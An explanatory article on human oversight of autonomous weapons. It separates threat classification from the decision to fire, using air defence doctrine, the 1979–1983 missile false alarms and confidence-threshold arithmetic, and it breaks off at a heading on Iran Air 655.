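# Human oversight of autonomous use-of-force decisions: separating the classification of a threat from the decision to respond

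## The decisions between detecting an object and firing at it

Human oversight of autonomous use-of-force decisions is an area of military practice, law and engineering concerned with what people still decide when a machine can find a target and attack it. These problems arose first in air defence, because aircraft and missiles arrive before a crew can discuss them. They now also arise with armed drones and software that proposes targets for air strikes.

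Much of the argument depends on distinguishing two judgements that people conflate in ordinary speech. Classification is the judgement of what a detected object is, for example an airliner, a missile or an enemy vehicle. The response decision is the choice to fire, hold, warn, wait or ask someone, given that classification. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target. A gate is any condition that must be met before a classification can lead to the use of force.

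An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. US policy defines it in nearly the same words. One piece of software may handle both the classification of a threat and the decision to fire, with no step between them. Armed forces nevertheless keep the two separate in their chains of command, largely because they fear shooting down their own aircraft and widening a war by accident.

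### One unidentified aircraft

Suppose a radar on a defended coast picks up an aircraft 120 nautical miles out, flying towards it at 480 knots. The aircraft covers eight miles a minute and will be overhead in fifteen minutes. If it carries a missile with a range of 40 miles, the defenders have ten minutes before it can fire. An aircraft approaching at the same speed but at a hundred feet would stay below the radar's horizon until it was roughly 20 miles away, two and a half minutes from being overhead. Whether a person can take part in the later steps depends heavily on how much time the defenders have.

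*AJP-3.3*, NATO's air doctrine, lists the tasks of active air defence as detection, identification, assessment, interception and engagement. Detection requires only a decision about whether an echo is an object at all. Machines make this decision everywhere, by comparing the strength of each radar return with a threshold that engineers or operators have set. Raising the threshold keeps birds and wave crests off the screen but also loses small drones.

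A single detection gives little more than a position. To obtain a course and speed, a machine process or a human operator has to link successive detections into a track. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the shared air defence manual of the US armed forces, defines a track as a digital representation of an object. Every later judgement attaches to the track rather than to the aircraft, so if two aircraft cross and the software swaps their tracks, the label "friendly" moves to the wrong aircraft.

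Classification assigns the object a label, which in US practice is usually friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The evidence for it comes in two grades. Positive identification relies on physical evidence about the object: a pilot's view of it, its point of origin, the signals it emits, the characteristics of its radar echo, or its answer to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio challenge to which a friendly transponder returns a coded reply. Procedural identification relies on whether an aircraft obeys airspace rules. An aircraft that keeps to the prescribed routes, heights and times counts as friendly. The defenders may assume that one that does not is hostile, unless they have positively identified it as something else. A lost civilian pilot can therefore fail the procedural test just as a bomber can. With IFF, a valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend,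 but silence may mean an enemy, a broken transponder or an airliner, which carries no military equipment.

Software can do this entire step. Aircraft carriers, ships with the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot missile batteries all have an automatic identification function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept its use to save time and labour when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and protection for enemies the software has labelled as friendly.

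Threat evaluation means judging what an object could do and how soon. The evidence is mostly the object's heading, speed, height, and distance from whatever the defenders have to protect. A computer can immediately calculate the time to closest approach, but no sensor measures intent, so somebody has to infer it from the object's position and movement. Identity alone does not determine the level of threat, since a confirmed enemy aircraft on its way home may matter less than an unknown one descending towards a city.

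The response decision arises only then. With ten minutes available, the commander of the coastal battery can keep watching, call the aircraft on an emergency frequency, send a fighter to look, ask a superior, or fire. Several of these choices produce evidence as well as delay. For example, a fighter pilot flying alongside can positively identify an unknown aircraft. The Joint Chiefs want crews to use every opportunity the timeline allows to resolve doubts about the track and its identity before firing. A machine can make this decision too, in the sense that its designers can program a fixed response to a given label. Some surface-to-air systems can detect and engage targets automatically when there are too many for the crew to handle.

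Operators can sometimes stop a missile after launching it. US forces use three standard fire control orders. "Engage" directs or authorises a unit to fire at a designated target. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence, but missiles already in the air may continue to the target. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, which requires the unit to stop those missiles as well if technically possible. Whether it can do so depends on the missile's design, and often it cannot. A missile that homes on radar energy reflected from the target loses its guidance when the ship or battery switches off the beam, whereas one with its own seeker may need no further help from the people who launched it.

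### What a correct classification leaves open

Even if a war is under way and the crew has correctly identified an aircraft as an enemy bomber, which is a lawful target, it does not follow that the battery should fire. Deciding whether to attack involves more than identifying a target, as the broadcaster A News noted in November 2026 in an account of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, imposes three different duties here. The treaty that states them most fully is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol's definition of "attack" includes violence in defence as well as in offence, so the duties apply to a battery protecting its own coast.

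Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. This is the rule closest to classification, but an object's type does not always determine its legal status. For example, a military transport is protected when it serves as a medical aircraft, and an airliner may lose its protection when it is full of soldiers on their way to the front.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This cannot be judged from information about the bomber alone, because it depends on what is below the bomber and on the military advantage of destroying it at that moment. The Joint Chiefs tell missile defence planners to consider the debris from an interception and how built-up the ground below is. The lawful response to a bomber may therefore differ depending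 on whether it is over the sea or a suburb, even though its classification is the same.

The duty of precaution applies to the attacker's conduct throughout the sequence above, from the first doubtful label to the abort. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

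Surrender shows most clearly the gap between classifying a threat and deciding how to respond. The Protocol protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and abstains from any hostile act, and it also forbids attacks on people who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Suppose the bomber's crew wants to defect and says so by radio. Software that recognises aircraft types will still correctly classify the plane as an enemy bomber, even though the lawful response has changed.

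Policy can forbid a shot that the law would permit. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, lists political as well as legal purposes for them. They may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion, or they may limit escalation. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a rule against firing air-to-air weapons at a target that the pilot cannot see, or at one across an international boundary. Such a rule can forbid firing at an aircraft across the border even when it has been correctly identified as a bomber.

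### Firing without knowing what the object is

Conversely, a crew may sometimes fire lawfully at something it has not identified. US forces work under Standing Rules of Engagement, which were first published in 1994 and, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security, most recently updated in 2005. Orders for particular theatres derive from these rules. In self-defence, the rules rely mainly on two terms, hostile act and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the rules designate for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of such force.

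Both definitions concern conduct and mention neither nationality nor type, so they can allow the use of force without identification. Commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The Joint Chiefs add, however, that forces should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, and that the response should not exceed what the threat requires.

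Identifying hostile intent means predicting what someone will do rather than observing a hostile act, and people's record of making that prediction is not reassuring. Gaston (2017) quotes an investigator who called the way US troops in particular used self-defence and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012, and adds that other military studies echoed the finding. Gaston also reports the opposite complaint from a British soldier, who said that the narrower view of self-defence taken by most European states created a much higher risk of soldiers going home in body bags. These judgements concern troops on the ground. An air defence crew usually has less evidence, because it cannot see a face or a weapon and has to infer intent from a course, a height and an unanswered radio call.

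US forces use "positive identification" in two easily confused senses. In air defence it means physical evidence of what an object is. On the cards that US ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003, it meant reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. The second sense includes a legal conclusion, so a recogniser built to satisfy the first does not satisfy the second, even if it never makes a mistake.

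### Who may identify and who may fire

The separation is explicit in US air defence, where the Joint Chiefs define three authorities that different people can hold. Identification authority is the authority to label an unknown contact. Commit authority allows an echelon to order preparations, such as moving a fighter into position to intercept or telling a missile unit to track and target. Engagement authority permits the decision to use a weapon. The Joint Chiefs' manual states, "Commit authority does not imply engagement authority." Even where one unit holds both, the decision to engage is still separate. As a conflict develops, the joint force commander may delegate commit authority to a local commander but keep engagement authority at a higher level, so that a subordinate does not escalate by accident.

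In the coastal example, then, a sector commander might label the aircraft hostile and have a battery lock on to it, but still have to ask permission before the battery fires. These terms come from the 2017 edition of the manual, which the Joint Chiefs reissued in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists the replacement of one verb in the definition of combat identification among the resulting edits to air force doctrine.

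How far down engagement authority goes depends on the kind of threat. In the typical pattern the Joint Chiefs describe, the smallest short-range units may decide whether to engage cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft, and surface-to-air missile units may decide on ballistic missiles, but decisions on crewed enemy aircraft normally stay with a sector commander or someone higher. This pattern reflects the time available and perhaps also how serious a mistake would be. Politics can also change who holds the authority. In December 2025 the Pentagon replaced about ten older memoranda on drones over US territory with a single policy, and the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* stresses the discretion of commanders on the ground to defend military airspace. Such a change affects who may respond but not how threats are classified.

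The two decisions are not completely separate, however. The manual defines combat identification as characterising an object accurately enough "to support an engagement decision", and the accuracy required depends on what the commander fears. Under a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, the Joint Chiefs accept that a commander may have to rely on weaker identification and run a greater risk of friendly fire, because a single missed attacker could be worse. The consequences of firing or not firing then determine how certain the classification must be. A confidence threshold, the probability that a classification must reach before a given response is allowed, expresses this trade-off as a number. The label "hostile" is not purely factual either, since its meaning and the criteria for engagement can change with the rules of engagement.

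People set those criteria well before an aircraft appears on radar. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that debate about autonomous weapons concentrates too much on the weapon and too little on targeting, a process in which people make decisions at many stages. In NATO practice, the political leadership approves sets of targets before the military cycle begins, and Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. This account covers planned attacks, where the target is on a list for some time before anyone strikes it. An air defence crew has no such list, but the argument still partly applies. Someone approved the corridors, the identification criteria and the order in which to protect ports, airfields and cities before the unknown aircraft appeared, and those choices determine much of what will happen to it.

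### Gates that change while the aircraft does not

The clearest check on firing in air defence is the weapons control status, which sets the conditions under which fighters and surface units may engage. US forces use three statuses. Under weapons tight, the normal status, units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defence or on the order of proper higher authority. The rules of engagement and the right of self-defence apply under all three, so the table leaves self-defence out.

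| Label on the track | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Do not fire | Do not fire | Do not fire |
| Unknown | May fire | Do not fire | Only if ordered |
| Hostile | May fire | May fire | Only if ordered |

The middle row matters most. Defenders may not fire at an unidentified aircraft under weapons tight, but they may under weapons free, so the aircraft can become a permitted target without anything about it changing. For example, a commander may declare weapons free around important government buildings while the surrounding area stays weapons tight. An unidentified aircraft then becomes a permitted target when it crosses from one area into the other. Commanders can also set different statuses for ballistic missiles and aircraft at the same time.

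A separate scale rates the likelihood of attack as white (improbable), yellow (probable) or red (imminent or in progress). The Joint Chiefs specify that a change of colour should not automatically dictate a particular action, which keeps the estimate of danger separate from the permission to act on it. US forces generally send that permission, the weapons control status, by voice and text chat rather than over the data links that carry the tracks. A battery with up-to-date tracks could therefore be working from an outdated weapons control status.

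### Approval, veto and permission in advance

There are three basic ways to place a person between a machine's classification and the weapon. With ratification, an operator must approve a target the machine has proposed before the weapon is used. With a veto, an operator can stop an engagement that will otherwise go ahead. With pre-authorisation, a person permits fire on a class of objects before any particular object appears. If the operator does nothing, a system that needs ratification will not fire, but one that gives the operator only a veto will. Pre-authorisation may leave no later decision to make, though many systems could combine it with a veto in whatever seconds remain before firing.

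Human commands have the same structure among themselves. Under what the Joint Chiefs call centralised control, a unit must ask a higher echelon for permission to engage each track. This is the normal arrangement for aircraft, and it works like ratification. Under decentralised control, the higher echelon watches and intervenes by exception, which resembles a veto. A unit that has lost all communications fights on under its existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier directives, which amounts to pre-authorisation. The manual calls this last condition "autonomous operations", meaning that the crew is cut off from its headquarters, regardless of the degree of automation.

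Public debate more often uses the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which correspond roughly to ratification, veto, and pre-authorisation with no means of intervening. These phrases do not specify which decision the human takes part in. When the Joint Chiefs write "no man in the loop" about Aegis and Patriot, they mean automatic identification, not automatic firing. An operator can therefore be "in the loop" because they approve the shot, even if no person has examined the classification it is based on.

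The legal duties described above are hardest to meet under pre-authorisation. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argued that the core problem is that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so its user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place. The user has to judge proportionality for a whole class of future attacks, near civilians whose positions nobody yet knows. They proposed requiring enough control for reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects, through limits on the type of target, the area and duration of use, and the presence of civilians, with human supervision where necessary. Such limits are fairly easy to state for a system that fires only at incoming shells over open sea, but much harder for one that searches for and attacks vehicles on a road.

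Meaningful human control is a disputed standard requiring people to keep real, not nominal, control over the use of force. Most states and commentators accept that autonomous weapons need some human control, but Ekelhof found no agreement on what the phrase means or on whether the control should apply to the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

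## Missile warning alarms, 1979 to 1983: confidence thresholds and staged commitment

During the Cold War, American warning computers reported possible Soviet missile attacks dozens of times a year, and each time people had to decide how far to act on the report. These cases are unusually well documented because the US Senate investigated the failures of 1980 and archives have since released memoranda that officials wrote within days of the alarms. The weapons were nuclear and the decision to fire belonged to a president, but the commander of the coastal battery must also decide how sure to be before each step towards force.

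NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, ran the warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explained to the Senate Armed Services Committee how the centre worked. Satellites could detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars could detect the missile itself some minutes later. The two relied on different physics so that each could check the other. An intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take much less.

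Four command posts received missile warning information: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) with its bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results.

### Three conferences

Staged commitment means moving towards force in steps. Each step requires more evidence or higher authority than the last, and people can still stop after taking it. In the United States, the steps were three kinds of conference call.

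| Conference | Who took part | What it was for | Times called, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Evaluating the sensor data | 3,850 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judging the threat and ordering first steps to help forces survive | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Deciding on a response | 0 |

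Of the 3,850 display conferences, 3,703 were routine, called because a sensor had picked up a harmless phenomenon or technicians had changed its position or settings. The other 147 concerned possible threats to North America. The designers accepted this many conferences because a less sensitive satellite might miss a launch, and a call between duty officers takes little effort.

Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists five because it includes an alarm on 6 June 1980. But a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference, so four is probably right.

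The commander of NORAD decided whether to move from the first stage to the second by judging whether a threat was possible. At the second stage the commander expressed confidence in words rather than numbers, and an assessment of "medium" or "high" met the threshold for moving the conference straight to the third. SAC's duty officer had separate instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of missile attack, whether or not anyone had called a conference.

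### High confidence in a falling rocket body

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered a more urgent call that would have included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

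Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence, and Odom called that report accurate because the radar was tracking a real object, a decaying space object. A listener could not tell from the phrase "high confidence" whether NORAD was confident that the sensor was working, that it was tracking a real object, or that the object was a missile.

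On the night of 14 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that the "fan" of places one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The classification of the launches as real was correct, but the threat evaluation was wrong.

Odom also noticed that referring a decision upwards brings in more authority but not necessarily more evidence. He wrote that he could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly in October, but they would have had only the same uncertain data.

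### November 1979: a test on the live displays

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that no sensor had detected. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning display and that the system had automatically sent it to the other command posts. The staff in Cheyenne Mountain could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

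Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute, because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Brown wrote that the conference judged the threat spurious in less than six minutes; the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

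NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that is still repeated but that the National Security Archive called a distortion in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

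Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* contradicts this, reporting that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews were sent to their planes. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event, but he also had good reason to reassure Carter. In a handwritten note on Brown's memorandum, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter called the episode a serious mistake that "should have been reported to me immediately".

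Brown told Carter that a new rule on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data were mistaken for real data twice in two days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a radar that was not yet operational processed a simulated target as real on 5 March, and an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly on 6 March. Each error led to a display conference, but no forces moved. NORAD eventually moved such testing to a separate facility, at a cost of $16 million, according to GAO.

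### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them a filler message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In late May 1980 a circuit in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. Brown described these errors to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

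On 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a step it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The duty officer at the Pentagon did not call a display conference until the display there also began to show 200 missiles, twelve minutes after SAC's first false figure.

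By then all the posts believed the data were false. The duty officer nevertheless raised the call to a threat assessment conference, partly, as Hart and Goldwater reported, to make sure that everybody knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level triggered standard preparations, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

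The fault returned on 6 June, despite a software change meant to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators traced the alarms to one failed 46-cent chip. According to the National Security Archive, Brown nonetheless told a surprised Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had correctly evaluated erroneous information and that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. The officers had three reasons to doubt the warning: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and officers at different posts saw different figures. All three depended on having something to compare the warning with. According to Brown's memorandum, direct sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, which is why the officers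 suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Without the sensor data, equally skilled officers would have had much less evidence to judge by.

GAO took a harsher view in testimony to Congress in 1985, saying that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". This does not quite contradict the senators' judgement. They were asking about a nuclear launch, which was many steps away, whereas the bombers had been preparing to move in response to a communications fault.

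After the false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980, SAC adopted a stricter rule for alerting its forces. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper for the Joint Chiefs, said SAC would now wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the system or until direct sensor data arrived. Hart and Goldwater also considered whether to merge the warning function into SAC. They advised keeping responsibility for deciding whether the country was under attack separate from responsibility for responding, since both decisions would be made under incredible pressure and involve different considerations. Nobody they asked disagreed, but they admitted that the question had received little or no formal study.

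### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the alarm as false. According to Physics Today, he did so because an American first strike would have used far more than five missiles, he doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing. RFE/RL reports that the satellite system had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for a launch, and that the program that should have filtered out such reflections failed.

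The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* describes Petrov's decision not to report an attack as a breach of his instructions to pass the information up the chain of command. He told the BBC that nobody would have criticised him for reporting one.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputes the usual popular claim that Petrov saved the world. On his research site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he points out that this claim assumes the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles on warning of an attack. Podvig argues that it had instead built its forces to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever survived, though he allows that the full story is more complicated. If Podvig is right, a false classification caused by cloud tops would not have been enough to trigger a launch, because the Soviet Union would have waited for an actual attack.

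### What an alarm is worth

Most of an accurate detector's alarms can be false if what it detects is rare. Suppose that one object in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector raises an alarm for 99% of hostile objects (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

Out of 100,000 objects, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm for 999 of the 99,900 harmless objects. So 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, and the probability that an alarm means a real threat is about 9%. The base rate is the frequency of hostile objects before anyone looks at the evidence, which here is one in 1,000. The base rate for a Soviet missile attack in peacetime was far lower.

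If a second detector of the same quality examines the 1,098 objects, and its errors are independent of the first one's, it raises an alarm for about 98 of the 99 hostile objects and 10 of the 999 harmless ones. An object with two alarms is therefore hostile with a probability of about 98/108, or 91%. If the second detector raises no alarm, the probability falls from 9% back to the original base rate of one in 1,000. The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 made roughly this inference when they looked for satellite and radar data and found none.

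The gain from a second detector depends on its being independent of the first. An independent detector repeats 1% of the first one's false alarms, but it will repeat more if the two share a computer or a data line, or if both tend to mistake sunlit clouds for missile launches.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | Probability of a real threat after two alarms |
|---|---|
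| 1% (independent) | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

Even a modest overlap in the equipment behind two alarms makes the second much weaker as confirmation, and if the overlap is complete, the second adds no evidence. In June 1980 the displays at SAC and the Pentagon both showed missiles, but the figures had come through the same faulty equipment. The four additional launches reported to Petrov in 1983 came from the system that had reported the first, so they were much weaker evidence than reports from separate sensors would have been. He also had reason to think that a malfunction was more likely than a real attack to produce a report of five missiles.

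### Where the threshold comes from

Whether 91% is enough to fire depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, Cw the loss from firing on a harmless object, and Cm the loss from sparing a hostile one. Assume that a correct choice has zero loss.

Firing is a mistake when the object is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Holding fire is a mistake when the object is hostile, and costs p × Cm on average. Firing is the better choice when

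(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm, which rearranges to p > Cw / (Cw + Cm).

With invented values of Cw = 20 and Cm = 5, the threshold is 20/25, or 80%. One alarm, at 9%, is far below that, but two independent alarms, at 91%, exceed it.

A commander can often do something other than fire or hold, such as send a fighter pilot to look at the aircraft. Suppose this check always shows whether the aircraft is hostile, and the fuel, risk and time it takes count as a loss of 1. The commander then always chooses correctly, so the total loss is 1 whatever the aircraft turns out to be. If p is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, holding without checking has an expected loss of 5p, which is less than 1 when p is below 0.2. Firing without checking has an expected loss of 20(1 − p), which is less than 1 only when p is above 0.95. Between 0.2 and 0.95, the commander should check.

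The object with two alarms, at 91%, now falls in the middle band. Firing on it at once has an expected loss of about 1.85, compared with 1 for the check. With the same object and classifier, a rule that allowed only "fire" or "hold" would have led to firing.

The limits move when people change their minds about the costs:

| Cost of firing on a harmless object | Cost of sparing a hostile one | Threshold without a check | Hold below | Fire above |
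|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.976 | 0.2 | 0.995 |

When a check with a loss of 1 is available, the lower limit depends only on the loss from missing an attacker, and the upper limit only on the loss from attacking the wrong object. A classifier can't supply either figure. An engineer can measure how often the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, but somebody has to judge how much worse that mistake is than a bomb on the port. If the threshold appears only as a setting of 0.8 in the software, a programmer may have made that judgement without noticing.

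The formula also assumes that firing is right whenever the object is hostile. The surrendering bomber and the bomber over a suburb are both counterexamples, so meeting the threshold can be necessary for firing but not sufficient.

### Why commitment comes in stages

Each step towards force has its own threshold, because mistakes at each step do different amounts of harm. On the same invented scale, suppose that starting the bombers' engines needlessly does 0.1 units of harm, while leaving the crews in their barracks during a real attack does 5. The threshold for starting engines is then 0.1/5.1, or about 2%. A single alarm, with a 9% probability of a real attack, justifies starting the engines but falls far short of justifying the launch of an attack. SAC's willingness to act on ambiguous data follows the same logic, provided that the step does little harm and people can reverse it.

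Good preparations also allow more time for the later decision. If the bombers can escape, waiting for better evidence no longer risks losing them. Suppose this reduces Cm from 5 to 2 while Cw remains 20. The threshold for firing without a check rises from 0.8 to 0.91, and two alarms no longer quite reach it. The Soviet posture that Podvig describes goes further, because a country confident that enough of its missiles would survive can ignore a warning entirely.

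This scheme assumes that human control consists of trained officers comparing sources before taking any step they cannot reverse. The American alarms support that assumption fairly well for the largest steps, but less well for the smaller ones, where engines started and an aircraft took off because a checklist required it.

### Calibration, and inputs the software has not seen

This arithmetic requires a value for p. Modern classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, which can be treated as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, for example, about 90% of the objects given a score of 0.9 really are hostile. Engineers test calibration by grouping past predictions by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its predictions that turned out to be correct. They can rescale scores that are too high.

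Calibration is different from accuracy. If one in 1,000 objects is hostile, software that gives every object a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish hostile objects from the rest.

The accuracy of a confidence score also depends on where the classifier is used. Suppose engineers test the detector described above on a collection in which half the objects are hostile, so that there are enough examples to learn from. An alarm in that collection is right 99% of the time, and the software learns to give it a score of 0.99. In the field, where one object in 1,000 is hostile, the same alarm is right only 9% of the time, even though the sensors work as well as before. The software still gives it a score of 0.99, which is above the firing limit of 0.95.

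Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but in missile warning nobody knew it. NORAD had plenty of experience with false alarms from the 3,850 display conferences but none with a real attack, so there was no way to test whether "high confidence" assessments were right as often as the term implied.

Unfamiliar objects are a harder problem because a standard classifier divides its score among the labels it knows, so an object that fits none of them still gets a label, sometimes with a high score. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that war makes this worse, because the surroundings change as a conflict goes on and armies change their uniforms. They conclude that testing before deployment cannot establish that a weapon will remain reliable. Their paper does not measure how fast accuracy or calibration declines. Retraining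 on recent data can repair some of the loss, but people must first find out what the new objects were, which is difficult if the weapon has destroyed them.

An enemy can also choose inputs to cause a mistake. A score based on past cases estimates how often similar-looking objects were hostile when nobody was exploiting the software. That estimate is out of date once an enemy learns which radar echo or transponder reply gets the label "friendly". Hart and Goldwater raised a related worry about people. They asked whether the controllers, who had recognised false data well, could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had preceded it. A system could be designed to give no score for unfamiliar inputs and pass them to an operator instead. This helps only if the operator has evidence the software lacks, and experiments on how well people check a machine's identification give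 reason for caution.

### Preparations that an enemy can see

Staged commitment relies on early steps having few consequences, but the other side may see those steps and react. If Soviet officers had seen American bombers starting their engines, they might reasonably have raised their estimate of the probability of war and begun preparations, which American sensors would then have detected. In 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials about this possible "chain reaction". One official, whom the National Security Archive quotes but does not name, gave no assurance that it could not happen and hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

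None of the alarms set off a chain reaction, but that gives only limited reassurance. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November 1979 false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger", but he did so after the American press had reported it, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything at the time. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have launched the bombers, or done worse, if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. The few alarms that occurred happened outside such a crisis, so they cannot refute his argument.

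A visible preparation has a higher Cw than the cost of fuel alone suggests. Cw also rises with tension, and the confidence threshold should rise with it. But a crisis also makes a real attack more likely and a delay in alerting the crews more dangerous, so a single fixed threshold for engine starts is unlikely to suit both calm periods and crises. The stricter rule for SAC after June 1980 reduced needless alerts but meant some delay in alerting crews to a real attack.

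### When waiting loses the chance to respond

The other objection is delay, which is a serious concern in nuclear warning. According to Robert Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff, Brzezinski believed in November 1979 that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened once American war plans of the late 1970s included an option to launch while under attack. Earlier safeguards had included confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred, and a plan to launch before the enemy's missiles land leaves less time to do so.

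The same calculation can include the effect of delay. If the check again costs 1, with Cw = 20 and Cm = 5, but the commander has a 50% chance of losing the opportunity to stop a hostile object while checking, the expected cost of checking rises from 1 to 1 + 2.5p. Checking is then the best choice only when p is between 0.4 and 0.84, rather than between 0.2 and 0.95. For the object with two alarms, at 91%, the best choice changes from "check" back to "fire". If the chance of losing the opportunity rises above 75%, checking is not worthwhile at any value of p.

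The danger of waiting weakens the case for asking a person before responding, but it does not make the classification more certain. Where possible, it is better to make waiting safer by dispersing aircraft, hardening shelters or detecting objects further away. Defences with only seconds to act, such as the Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome, have little scope to do this, so their crews may have to give permission to fire before the threat appears.

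## Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

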